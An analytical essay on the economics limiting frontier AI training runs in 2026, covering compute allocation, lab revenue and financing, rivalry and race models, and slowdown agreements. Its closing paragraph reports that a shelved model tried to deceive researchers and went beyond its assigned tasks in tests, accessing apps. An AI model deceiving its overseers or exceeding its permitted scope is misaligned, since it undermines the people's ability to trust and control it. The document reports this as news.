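The situation was somewhat like this for part of 2026. In April, Axios reported that the industry wasn't buying enough computation to meet demand. But by the third quarter, Anthropic had got more chips through short-term contracts, which it described in its filing as significantly more expensive than its multi-year deals. For a lab that can do this, the true cost of using a chip for training is the price of a short-term replacement, which is usually much less than the average revenue from serving users. If the replacement cost 50 percent more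 than a chip under a long contract, a lab with an elasticity of 0.87 would make its training run 30 percent smaller.

Serving users could entirely prevent cheaper chips from enlarging training runs if the lab could not expand its budget and customers would buy unlimited tokens at today's price. An extra FLOP of serving would then earn the same revenue no matter how many FLOP the lab already had. The lab would enlarge its run only until one more FLOP of training was worth that amount, and it would use all further computation for serving, so the size of the run would no longer depend on the price of chips.

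But demand at current prices seems to be limited. Nolan reports that, according to Anthropic's filing, price reductions and discounts lowered the company's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. As tokens get cheaper, a lab gives up less revenue for each FLOP it uses for training.

Some chips that serve users can't be used for training. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their own cloud services, which accounted for about a tenth of Anthropic's computation in 2025. Epoch AI notes that a lab may not control the chips behind such services, and so may be unable to move them to research.

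### Agents and automated research

AI agents could raise demand for inference well beyond what chatbots need, because an agent can work for hours on a single request. Weekly users of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, more than tripled in the first two months of 2026 to 1.6 million, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). One report summarised in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory in AI chips shipped through 2027 could support between 33 and 171 million agents running frontier models at once. If 3 to 17 percent of OpenAI's users each kept one agent running around the clock, they would use all of that memory. The same memory could support billions of agents running efficient open models, so demand for chips depends heavily on which models people choose.

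Labs also run agents for their own research. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month in the autumn of 2026. At that rate it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so growth will have to slow soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails.

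Computation for these agents counts as research, so a lab's research spending can grow quickly without its final training runs getting any larger. Anthropic spent more on research compute in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Yet most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which would cost about $200 million, or 2 percent of the compute bill for those six months. Outsiders have guessed that Claude Mythos was trained on 200,000 H100s for three months. Even that run would cost only about $880 million at $2 per chip per hour, or a tenth of the bill.

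Automated research competes with large runs for chips, but it may also give labs a reason to do them, since agents may find methods that work best at large scale. Agents will also need some large experiments, because some ideas work in small models and fail in big ones. If agents make ideas plentiful, testing them could take up even more of the research budget and leave less for the final run. But a lab earns money from the results only once it uses them in a model it can sell, so it has a reason to keep some computation for final runs.

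### How serving helps training

Serving customers brings in revenue that pays for training, and the chips bought for serving can also do some of the training work. A lab needs enough chips for the busiest hours, which leaves some free at other times. Those chips are hard to use for pre-training, which needs many closely connected chips for months without interruption. They are better suited to generating synthetic data or to the generation stage of reinforcement learning, since both resemble serving. Specialised inference chips could do this work too, and using them to serve customers would free general-purpose chips for pre-training.

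Serving users also produces training data. When a customer runs a program that an agent wrote, or corrects one of its answers, the lab can learn whether the model succeeded, if the customer lets it use the data. Denain and Wu mention that Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models, which is some evidence that served answers are valuable to a competitor for training. The benefit to the lab itself is probably smaller, because a lab learns less from its own model's answers than a weaker competitor does.

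### Which way the share is moving

The evidence so far doesn't show a general shift of compute from research to serving. At OpenAI, serving's share of compute spending rose from about a quarter in 2024 to nearly half in 2025, but research spending still grew by 80 percent. At Anthropic, serving's share fell from about 40 percent in 2025 to less than a third in the first half of 2026, even though revenue in those six months was 3.6 times revenue in all of 2025. The two Anthropic figures come from different kinds of sources, so differences in accounting may explain some of the fall, but the figures give little support to the idea that serving customers was displacing research.

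22V Research (2026), which advises investors, expects the share of Anthropic's computation that earns revenue to rise. If serving users went from one third to two thirds of the total while the total doubled, research would have as much computation as before, so the largest training run could grow only by taking computation from experiments.

Such a shift can't continue forever, because serving can't take more than all of a lab's computation. If a lab's total computation quadruples every year, a fall in research's share from 50 to 12.5 percent cancels out one year of growth in research computation. A further fall to about 3 percent cancels out another. Once the share stops falling, research computation grows as fast as the total again, and so do the largest runs if they keep their share of it. Anthropic's compute spending alone has been roughly quadrupling every year. *Anthropic's compute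 spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts it at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023.

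## Limits on revenue and capital

Higher spending accounts for roughly three quarters of the growth in the size of training runs since 2020, and cheaper chips for about a quarter. If labs could no longer raise more money each year, their runs would grow much more slowly, but cheaper chips would still make them larger.

### What a frozen budget would do

Suppose a lab spends the same number of dollars on its largest run every year. The run then grows only as fast as computation per dollar, which has recently risen 1.49-fold a year. The time it takes to become ten times as large is

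ln 10 ÷ ln 1.49 = 5.8 years

compared with 1.4 years at the 5-fold pace since 2020. Starting from GPT-6 Astra's reported 10²⁷ FLOP, a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would arrive around 2032 instead of 2028. If chips improved by only 30 percent a year, the long-run rate that Epoch AI uses in its essay on the labs' share of computation, it would take 8.8 years.

| Yearly change in the run's budget | Yearly growth of the run | Time to a tenfold larger run |
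|---|---|---|
| Grows 3.5-fold (recent trend) | × 5.2 | 1.4 years |
| Doubles | × 3.0 | 2.1 years |
| Grows by 20% | × 1.8 | 4.0 years |
| Frozen | × 1.49 | 5.8 years |
| Falls by 20% | × 1.19 | 13 years |
| Falls by a third | × 1.0 | never |

If training budgets stopped growing, the price elasticity of demand for computation would be 1, and all further growth in training runs would come from cheaper chips. Runs would shrink only if budgets fell by more than about a third every year.

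If a lab stopped increasing its spending on computation, its growth would slow more gradually if it owned its chips than if it rented them. Suppose a lab that owns its chips has bought four times as much computation each year as the year before, and then holds its spending on new chips flat. Because the old chips keep working, its total computation still grows 2.1-fold in the first year, 1.8-fold in the second and 1.7-fold in the third. A lab that rents, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for most of their chips, has to pay for all its chips again every year, so with flat spending its computation grows only 1.49-fold a year from the start.

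A lab could also give its largest run more of the frozen budget. Raising the run's share from 2 to 10 percent would make it five times as large, as much as one year of growth at the recent pace. But the lab couldn't keep doing this.

### Revenue

Nolan reports that Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later. Quarterly growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter of 2026 to 47 percent in the third. At 47 percent a quarter, revenue would still grow 4.7-fold in a year, and quadrupling in a year requires 41 percent a quarter. If Anthropic kept growing at that pace, it could pay for a fourfold annual rise in compute spending out of revenue, but it could not if growth slowed much further.

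Small differences in revenue growth matter a lot because labs reserve computation far ahead. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, has said that slightly different weekly or monthly growth rates lead to very different outcomes a year or two later (24/7 Wall St., 2026). Revenue that grows 10 percent a month rises about 10-fold in two years, while at 15 percent it rises about 29-fold. A lab that planned for 15 percent and got 10 would have reserved almost three times as much computation as it could afford.

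Anthropic returned to an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the loss mainly to short-term contracts, which made up about half of the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on computation and infrastructure that quarter. If these contracts cost 50 percent more than long-term ones, Anthropic paid about $1.7 billion extra for them, three times the loss. The loss also includes $2 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's running costs exceed its revenue.

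OpenAI is in a weaker position. It spent $34 billion in 2025 and took in $13 billion in revenue, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue reached $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, but it lost $13.5 billion on its operations, according to *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026).

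| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth since the previous quarter | 47% | nearly 50% |
| Operating loss | $0.6 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Costs per dollar of revenue | $1.03 | $2.35 |

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and a fifth below target, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. Insiders blamed a disappointing reception for GPT-6.2 and customers who weren't increasing their spending. Two months is a short time, though, and OpenAI says its enterprise business doubled its annualised revenue in the third quarter.

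OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, according to *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026). That is almost as much as the about $50 billion it has committed to spending on computation this year. If investors stopped supplying money and its reserves ran out, OpenAI would have to cut its compute budget by much more than a third, and its training runs would probably shrink however cheap chips became.

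### Selling shares

Labs have so far covered such gaps mainly by selling shares. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Nearly all the money went to the company, because 801 million of the shares offered were new and only 24 million came from existing shareholders, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). At Anthropic's current rate of spending, $81 billion would pay for two years of computation. If that spending kept quadrupling every year, the money would last less than a year.

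OpenAI has had more trouble raising money. In September it set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation above $1.4 trillion, then lowered the target to $20 billion, and by early December it still hadn't closed the round. Landymore reports that investors dislike how little they can see of its finances and how fast it spends. A lab could still raise money at a lower valuation by selling a larger share of the company. At $1.25 trillion, the valuation OpenAI is now seeking, investors would get 1.6 percent of the company for $20 billion, and at half that valuation they would get 3.2 percent. The danger is that too few investors will want to buy at any price the owners would accept.

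Pressure from investors can also affect the share of the budget that goes to training. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff in a December memo to aim for "time-discounted revenue" and to plan around six months instead of two years, Constantin reports. A large training run takes time to earn back its cost. If the revenue arrives an average of two years after the spending, a lab that raises its required return from 15 to 40 percent a year would value that revenue a third less today. With the Chinchilla elasticity of 0.87, it would make the run 29 percent smaller. Brockman also said that OpenAI would keep investing to stay at the frontier of reasoning models, so the memo doesn't necessarily mean smaller runs.

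### Borrowing against future bills

A lab can commit future revenue to computation by signing a long lease, which someone else can borrow against. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic did this. In November 2025, when the company had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue, it announced a $50 billion expansion. By August 2026, lenders had provided nearly that much in debt.

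A company created for the deal borrows about $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips, which it leases to Anthropic for five years. It uses Anthropic's payments to repay the lenders, who can claim the chips if Anthropic stops paying. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, has promised to cover most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders receive 5.75 percent interest on the largest part of this protected debt. They demanded 8.5 percent on the other $4.5 billion, which has no such guarantee and is repaid last.

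Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres. Their developers lease them to Fluidstack, a cloud company that provides the space to Anthropic, and Google has agreed to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

The difference in interest rates raises the price of computation only modestly. Paying 8.5 percent interest instead of 5.75 percent on a five-year loan, repaid in equal yearly instalments, makes the chips about 8 percent more expensive, which cancels about two months of normal progress in computation per dollar. Even 12 percent interest would cancel only five months. Lenders are therefore more likely to limit training runs by refusing to lend than by charging too much.

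Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the labs' growth, because lenders committed most of this money before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone want to finance more than 20 gigawatts this way by 2028. At the same cost per gigawatt, the chips alone would require up to about $690 billion of debt.

Such growth depends on suppliers being willing and able to guarantee the debt, but their guarantees are least reliable when lenders need them most. If Anthropic couldn't pay, demand for AI would probably have fallen, so the chips would be worth less and Broadcom would be selling fewer of them. A supplier can safely guarantee one such deal, but guaranteeing twenty would make its finances depend on those of its customers.

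Labs have also signed large contracts directly. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computation and infrastructure, which equals 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 to $175 billion in expected compute payments outside that total. According to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI told investors in February that it would spend around $600 billion on compute, then raised the figure to $856 billion in July. Over the same months, it lowered its forecast of cash burn to $278 billion. Both changes can be right only if revenue or other savings make up the difference, and revenue has since fallen short.

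### The cloud companies' cash

Much of the money for new chips comes from the large technology companies that rent them to labs or use them for their own models. Big tech companies planned to spend $745 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026 (Morales, 2026, *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*). Until recently, they could pay for this from their other businesses. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. By the end of October, their spending had exceeded that cash (Ehsan, 2026, *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In*).

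These companies can still borrow, but the amounts would soon become very large. Their capital spending has been growing by about 70 percent a year. If it kept growing at that rate from $745 billion, while cash from operations started at the same level and grew by 20 percent a year, the annual gap would reach about $370 billion after one year and $1.1 trillion after two. Even these companies might struggle to borrow that much every year, so growth of 70 percent can't last long unless AI brings in far more revenue.

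The companies have nevertheless promised to keep spending. Their commitments exceed $3 trillion, made up of about $1.3 trillion in leases and $1.9 trillion in other purchases, according to a Bloomberg count reported in 凤凰网's *3万亿美元AI豪赌* (2026). Alphabet's share is over $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier, and Meta's is over $800 billion. Both now have negative free cash flow, meaning that their operations bring in less cash than they spend on new equipment and buildings. Oracle expects its free cash flow to stay negative until 2028. Some of the $3 trillion is not for data centres, and Meta will pay some of its leases over as long as 30 years, so the total is a poor guide to spending in any one year.

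Smaller cloud companies already complain of a shortage of money. The Information introduced a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda by claiming that capital, rather than computation, is becoming the main bottleneck. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimates that a gigawatt of capacity costs up to $50 billion. At that price, meeting the demand that the consulting firm McKinsey projects for 2030 could cost nearly $7 trillion. A shortage of money among smaller companies is compatible with Epoch AI's more optimistic view. Anthropic could borrow cheaply because Broadcom and Google backed it, but a small cloud company without such a partner must either pay more to borrow or build less.

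### Taking a larger share of existing computation

For a few years, the leading labs can grow faster than the industry that supplies them by taking a larger share of its output. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation worldwide at the end of 2025. OpenAI had about 1.7 million of them, Anthropic probably a little over a million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Google and Meta together owned about a third of the world's AI computing capacity, but they used much of it for cloud customers, advertising and recommendations. Even counting the frontier labs inside Google and Meta, the top five labs probably used less than half of the total.

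Epoch AI calls the rest headroom. In its illustration, two labs go from 20 to 80 percent of the world's capacity in about five years, assuming that world capacity triples every year. But according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, world capacity grew only 2.6-fold in the latest year measured. At that rate, the same rise would take just over three years if the labs grew as fast as in the illustration.

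Once the labs use most of the world's AI computation, they can grow only as fast as the total does. New computation equals capital spending multiplied by computation per dollar, so to keep buying four times as much each year, the industry has to raise its spending by a factor of

4 ÷ 1.49 = 2.7

every year. With chips improving at 30 percent a year, the factor would be 3.1. Epoch AI puts the starting point at perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. The table shows where different growth rates would lead by 2030.

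| Yearly growth in computation bought | Yearly growth in capital spending | Capital spending in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| × 4 | × 2.7 | $19 trillion |
| × 3 | × 2.0 | $8 trillion |
| × 2.5 | × 1.7 | $4.7 trillion |
| × 1.49 | none | $1 trillion |

The scenario in the first row would require roughly a sixth of the world's current economic output. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI made the economy grow dramatically faster. Otherwise, growth in the labs' computation has to slow by about the end of the decade.

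Chip prices would still matter during the slowdown. If capital spending grew 1.7-fold a year and computation 2.5-fold, cheaper chips would account for 44 percent of the growth, compared with about a quarter of the growth in training runs since 2020. Faster progress in chips would also reduce the money needed. If computation per dollar doubled every year, the industry could quadruple the computation it buys each year by doubling its spending.

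### Slower computation and slower progress

Investors pay for larger training runs because they expect better models, so a slowdown in computation could also reduce the revenue meant to pay for more computation. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much more slowly models would improve. It measures ability by METR's *time horizon*, the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent can complete with a 50% success rate. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

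Their model has two parts. The time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and labs improve those algorithms by running experiments:

growth rate of efficiency ∝ E^λ ÷ A^β

Here E is the computation spent on experiments and A is the efficiency already reached. Because A is in the denominator, each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Efficiency can keep growing at a steady rate only if E^λ grows as fast as A^β, so in the long run

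growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

If experiments and training grow together, both sources of progress are proportional to the growth of computation. The time horizon then grows at

*s* × (1 + λ/β) × growth of computation

where *s* is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by one percent. Halving the growth rate of computation halves the growth rate of the horizon, even though half of the progress comes from better algorithms.

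Whitfill and colleagues estimate *s* at 0.454 and take λ/β to be about 0.95, based on earlier work, which gives a factor of 0.89. If a frozen budget limited growth in computation to 1.49-fold a year, the time horizon would double about every two years instead of every seven months.

One forecast uses OpenAI's September 2025 projection of its compute spending up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. It predicts that agents able to complete month-long tasks half the time will arrive in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the old trend would suggest. Agents that complete such tasks 80 percent of the time are delayed by seven years, because more of the progress needed to reach that level would happen after the slowdown begins.

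Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose with computation in a nearly straight line, as their forecast requires, but it levelled off somewhat among the largest models. If that levelling off is real, slowdowns cause much longer delays, and AI would become able to complete week-long tasks half the time seven years late instead of two. They don't consider the evidence decisive because it covers only two families. OpenAI has also raised its spending plans since 2025, so the forecast may start from too low a projection, although OpenAI's recent revenue makes the higher plans doubtful.

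### Whether AI research could make up for it

The most questionable assumption is that only computation for experiments improves algorithms. It rules out a *software-only singularity*, in which AI systems improve their successors' algorithms faster and faster without needing more chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this, and in an appendix they add human researchers to the model, with research depending two thirds on labour and one third on experiments. In that version, halving the growth of computation slows the time horizon's growth by 45 percent instead of 50, because the number of researchers keeps rising.

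AI researchers would make a bigger difference, because better algorithms let a lab run more of them on the same chips. Suppose that the amount of AI labour grows in proportion to both computation and algorithmic efficiency. With *g* for the growth rate of computation and the same values as before, the efficiency of algorithms grows at

0.95*g* ÷ (1 − 0.67 × 0.95) = 2.6*g*

instead of 0.95*g*. With a frozen budget, the time horizon would then double about every 13 months instead of every two years. Progress would be much faster, but still proportional to the growth of computation, and it would eventually stop if computation stopped growing.

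The result changes completely if better algorithms also make each AI researcher more capable. If a 1 percent gain in efficiency increased AI labour by 2 percent, the product in the denominator would double to about 1.27. Each improvement would then lead to a larger one, and progress would accelerate even with a fixed number of chips. But the formula assumes that labour can fairly easily replace experiments. If every new idea needs a large experiment, extra AI researchers will mostly wait for chips. Whitfill and Wu's estimates of how well labs can substitute between labour and experiments, 2.58 and −0.10, are too far apart to settle this.

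OpenAI's loss on code has fallen seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did before, which is hard to explain if progress depends only on computation. The seven-year delay is therefore best read as the outcome if AI contributes little to research, and so small a contribution looks less likely now than it did in 2025.

Faster software progress would not by itself enlarge training runs if budgets stayed fixed, but better models could bring in more revenue, and budgets would then grow.

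### The share sell-off of 2026

Investors became more cautious about AI in the autumn. The PHLX index of chip companies' shares fell by a quarter over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported in December. Landymore attributes the wider fall in AI shares to worries about spending and about stricter regulation after the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections. AI shares fell again on 3 December, after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed its revenue target.

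However, Anthropic went public during this sell-off. It sold shares at $83 each, above its planned range of $70 to $78, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). Investors were evidently still willing to invest huge sums in a lab with fast-growing revenue and small losses. One investor in both companies called OpenAI the biggest loser from Anthropic's share sale, so some of the money Anthropic raised may have come at OpenAI's expense.

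A shortage of money at one lab can lead to larger runs at another. Data centres already under construction will still open, and if OpenAI or a cloud company can't pay for its chips, somebody else can rent them for less, as internet companies did with the fibre left over from the telecom boom. In November, SpaceX offered its Blackwell chips at a discount of about 30 percent. A 30 percent fall in rents gives a lab 43 percent more computation for the same money. Anthropic could take advantage of such prices, because it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before its share sale.

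The largest training run in the industry would shrink only if every lab able to train one, including those inside Google and Meta, cut its spending faster than the price of computation fell. OpenAI could have to make such cuts within a year or two if its revenue stays flat and investors decline to fund it. But Google and Meta still have profitable advertising businesses and could pay for a run of a few billion dollars even if they had to cancel much of their planned construction.

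## Rivalry between labs and the expectation that the winner takes most

A lab may train a larger model than its own sales would justify if it expects the best model to attract most of the customers. Falling slightly behind could then lose it more money than the training run costs. The value of a run therefore depends partly on how much computation the other labs buy.

### A contest for one prize

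Suppose that n labs compete for a prize worth V dollars, and that each lab's chance of winning equals its share of all the computation they buy. If a lab spends x dollars and its rivals together spend R, its expected profit is

V × x/(x + R) − x

The price of computation doesn't appear, because every lab pays the same price. A lab that spends a quarter of the dollars gets a quarter of the FLOP, whether chips are cheap or expensive. It should keep spending until one more dollar adds only one dollar to its expected winnings:

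V × R/(x + R)² = 1

If the labs are all alike, R = (n − 1)x, which gives

x = V(n − 1)/n²

With four labs and a prize of $1 trillion, each lab spends $187.5 billion, nearly four times what OpenAI has committed to spend on computation in 2026. Together they spend $750 billion to win $1 trillion, so each lab's expected profit is only $62.5 billion.

If the price of computation halves, each lab still spends $187.5 billion and buys twice as many FLOP, so the elasticity is exactly 1. Rivalry keeps spending high but does not by itself make it grow as prices fall. This model could explain the 3.5-fold annual rise in the cost of the largest runs only if the prize the labs expected grew as quickly, or if computation became more decisive. Expectations are high. Anthropic, while preparing to go public, put its total addressable market at $30 trillion (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*), but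 that figure is the revenue that could in principle be earned from AI, not one winner's profit.

Rivalry matters most when a lab's sales would give it little reason to respond to cheaper chips. Suppose half the marginal value of a run comes from sales, with an elasticity of 0.5, and half from the contest, with an elasticity of 1. The overall elasticity is then 0.67. If better models brought in no extra sales, a lab would still double its run when the price halved, because otherwise its rivals would get ahead. This holds only while extra FLOP improve the model, because a larger run wouldn't raise a lab's chance of winning if it had run out of useful ways to train.

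### Patent races and safety races

Glenn Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) models such a contest as a race between firms for a patent. Investing more makes an early discovery more likely, but chance also affects who gets there first. When more firms join, each invests less, yet the discovery comes sooner. Loury also found that the firms together invest more than would be best for society. Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1980 that competition can make firms do too much research too quickly.

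In a patent race, cheaper computation also lets a lab win the prize sooner, which makes the prize worth slightly more today. Suppose four labs discount future profits by 10 percent a year and expect one of them to succeed in about a year and a half. If each lab's chance of success per year is proportional to its computation, halving the price makes each lab spend about 5 percent more, so the elasticity is 1.07 instead of 1.

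Labs can also try to win by taking less care. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, give each team a random capability between 0 and μ and let it choose a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. If no team knows anyone's capability, and each thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, every team chooses

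s = μ/n

or full safety if μ/n is above 1. With μ = 2, two teams take full precautions, but four teams choose s = 0.5 and face a 50 percent chance of disaster. If the four know each other's capabilities, the chance rises to 61 percent, because a leader with a rival close behind takes more risks.

This model doesn't include computation, but safety work takes time and chips that a lab could use for training. Rivalry can therefore increase both a lab's budget and the share of it that goes to its largest run.

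### What people at the labs say

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls that around 2017 OpenAI sought far more computation than it had originally planned, because it believed this was the only way to stay at the frontier. Pachocki now gives the same reason for the company's focus on having AI do AI research.

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed a petition for an international framework that could slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). They wrote that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Fortune (2026) reported that a researcher who resigned from Anthropic said companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors. These statements don't show how much of the labs' spending is due to rivalry, because blaming rivals is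 also a convenient excuse.

Some events support them, though. After a dispute over safety limits, the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026).

### How much second place is worth

If the winner receives W dollars and every other lab receives L, the labs compete only for the difference, so the same formula applies with V = W − L.

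Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and OpenAI is seeking one of $1.25 trillion. If these were the values of first and second place, the prize for winning would be the difference, $250 billion, and two equal labs would each spend $62.5 billion to win it. If the winner instead took the combined $2.75 trillion, each would spend about $690 billion. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI hasn't yet found enough investors at that price and because each valuation includes the chance that the company will win. But investors clearly don't think the second lab is nearly worthless.

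The lead has also changed often. Demirer and colleagues found that Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the OpenRouter marketplace at some point in 2025. The leading model usually kept the lead for only a few months, and different models led in different kinds of work. None of the ten most-used models at the end of the period existed ten months earlier.

Developers of open models are close behind. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that their models had trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026, slightly more than in October 2025. The gap in capability was about the same as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

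However, catching up in capability doesn't immediately win customers. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found that open models matched closed ones within three to six months. Yet closed models kept about 80 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter and over 95 percent of the revenue, although they cost six times as much on average. Many users stayed with closed models even when an open one was cheaper and better on benchmarks. OpenRouter handles less than 1 percent of the market, so these shares may not hold elsewhere. The shares also combine all closed models, and several labs divide that revenue.

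### Copying and the length of a lead

Distillation, which means training on a leading model's answers, helps followers catch up because it saves them much of the work of working out how to produce such answers. Labs try to prevent it. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, it hid the model's reasoning from users, and Pachocki says that preventing distillation was a secondary reason for doing so.

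A short lead makes each run less valuable but also makes labs compete more often. Suppose the leading lab earns an extra $5 billion a month, and four labs compete again each time the others catch up.

| Length of the lead | Prize per contest | Each lab's spending per contest | Each lab's spending per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | $20 billion | $3.75 billion | $11.25 billion |
| 12 months | $60 billion | $11.25 billion | $11.25 billion |

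Each lab spends the same amount per year in both cases, but with the shorter lead, it divides that money among three models. So fast followers can make individual runs smaller without reducing the labs' total spending. A lab may also decide that following is cheaper than leading and stop competing for first place.

A lead could last much longer if it helped a lab improve its AI faster. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps build the next generation. Suppose a lab is four months ahead when its AI becomes good enough to make research 50% faster. By the time its rival reaches that point four months later, the leader has made progress that would have taken six months at the old pace. Both labs then advance at the new speed, so the rival remains four months behind, but the gap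 in capability is 50% larger than before.

A four-month lag could therefore matter far more during rapid progress than it did in 2025. If the rival can't reproduce the speedup at all, the gap keeps growing. Epoch AI's comparison could also understate the lead, because labs use stronger models internally than the ones they sell.

AI still needs a lot of human help with research. OpenAI said in September that people still set its research priorities, Fortune (2026) reported. In more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours, people had to intervene at least once. A small lead may become decisive later, but the market hasn't been winner-takes-most so far.

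### Fewer labs

With fewer competitors, labs spend less in total, but the largest run does not necessarily shrink. The table uses the same $1 trillion prize.

| Equal labs | Spending per lab | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $90 billion | $900 billion |
| 4 | $187.5 billion | $750 billion |
| 3 | $222 billion | $667 billion |
| 2 | $250 billion | $500 billion |

If two of four labs dropped out, total spending would fall by a third, but each remaining lab would spend a third more. The contest ends only when one lab is left. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams to make a disaster less likely, but in this contest model a merger would also lead to larger runs.

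A wide lead reduces spending more reliably. If one dollar at the leading lab achieves as much as three dollars at its only rival, each lab spends $187.5 billion instead of $250 billion. The rival spends less because it is unlikely to win, and the leader doesn't need to spend as much to stay ahead.

### Agreements to slow down

If four equal labs all agreed to halve their spending, each would keep the same chance of winning and save about $94 billion. But if one lab raised its spending to $249 billion while the others kept to the agreement, its expected profit would rise from $156 billion to $221 billion. If one lab halved its spending alone, its chance of winning would fall from 25 to 14 percent and its expected profit from $62.5 billion to $49 billion. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Axios describes, in which each lab does better by racing, whatever the others do.

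An agreement therefore needs a way to check that everyone complies. Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators the same kind of access to a lab as its employees have, and Anthropic has committed to doing this. But Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that US antitrust law might prevent the labs from agreeing to pause, and Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination would need government support.

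Governments have so far asked for less than that. In September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). None of these limits the size of a training run. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

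An agreement among US labs would also leave out China, where developers of open models are catching up. The United States and China have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*), but that is far from an agreement to slow down. Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, and proposes speed limits instead.

The labs' response to cheaper chips would depend on what they agreed to limit. If they limited spending, runs would still grow in proportion to the computation each dollar bought, an elasticity of 1. If they limited how fast models improved, cheaper chips would save them money without making runs larger, and better algorithms would let them use fewer FLOP. Pachocki has proposed loss as a common measure for safety standards, even though publishing it gives competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's progress.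 Under a limit on how fast loss may fall, run size would respond to chip prices in much the same way as under a legal cap on FLOP.

### Models that labs can't release

A lab could also lose interest in larger runs if it expected that it could not sell the resulting models. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help. But in tests the model tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

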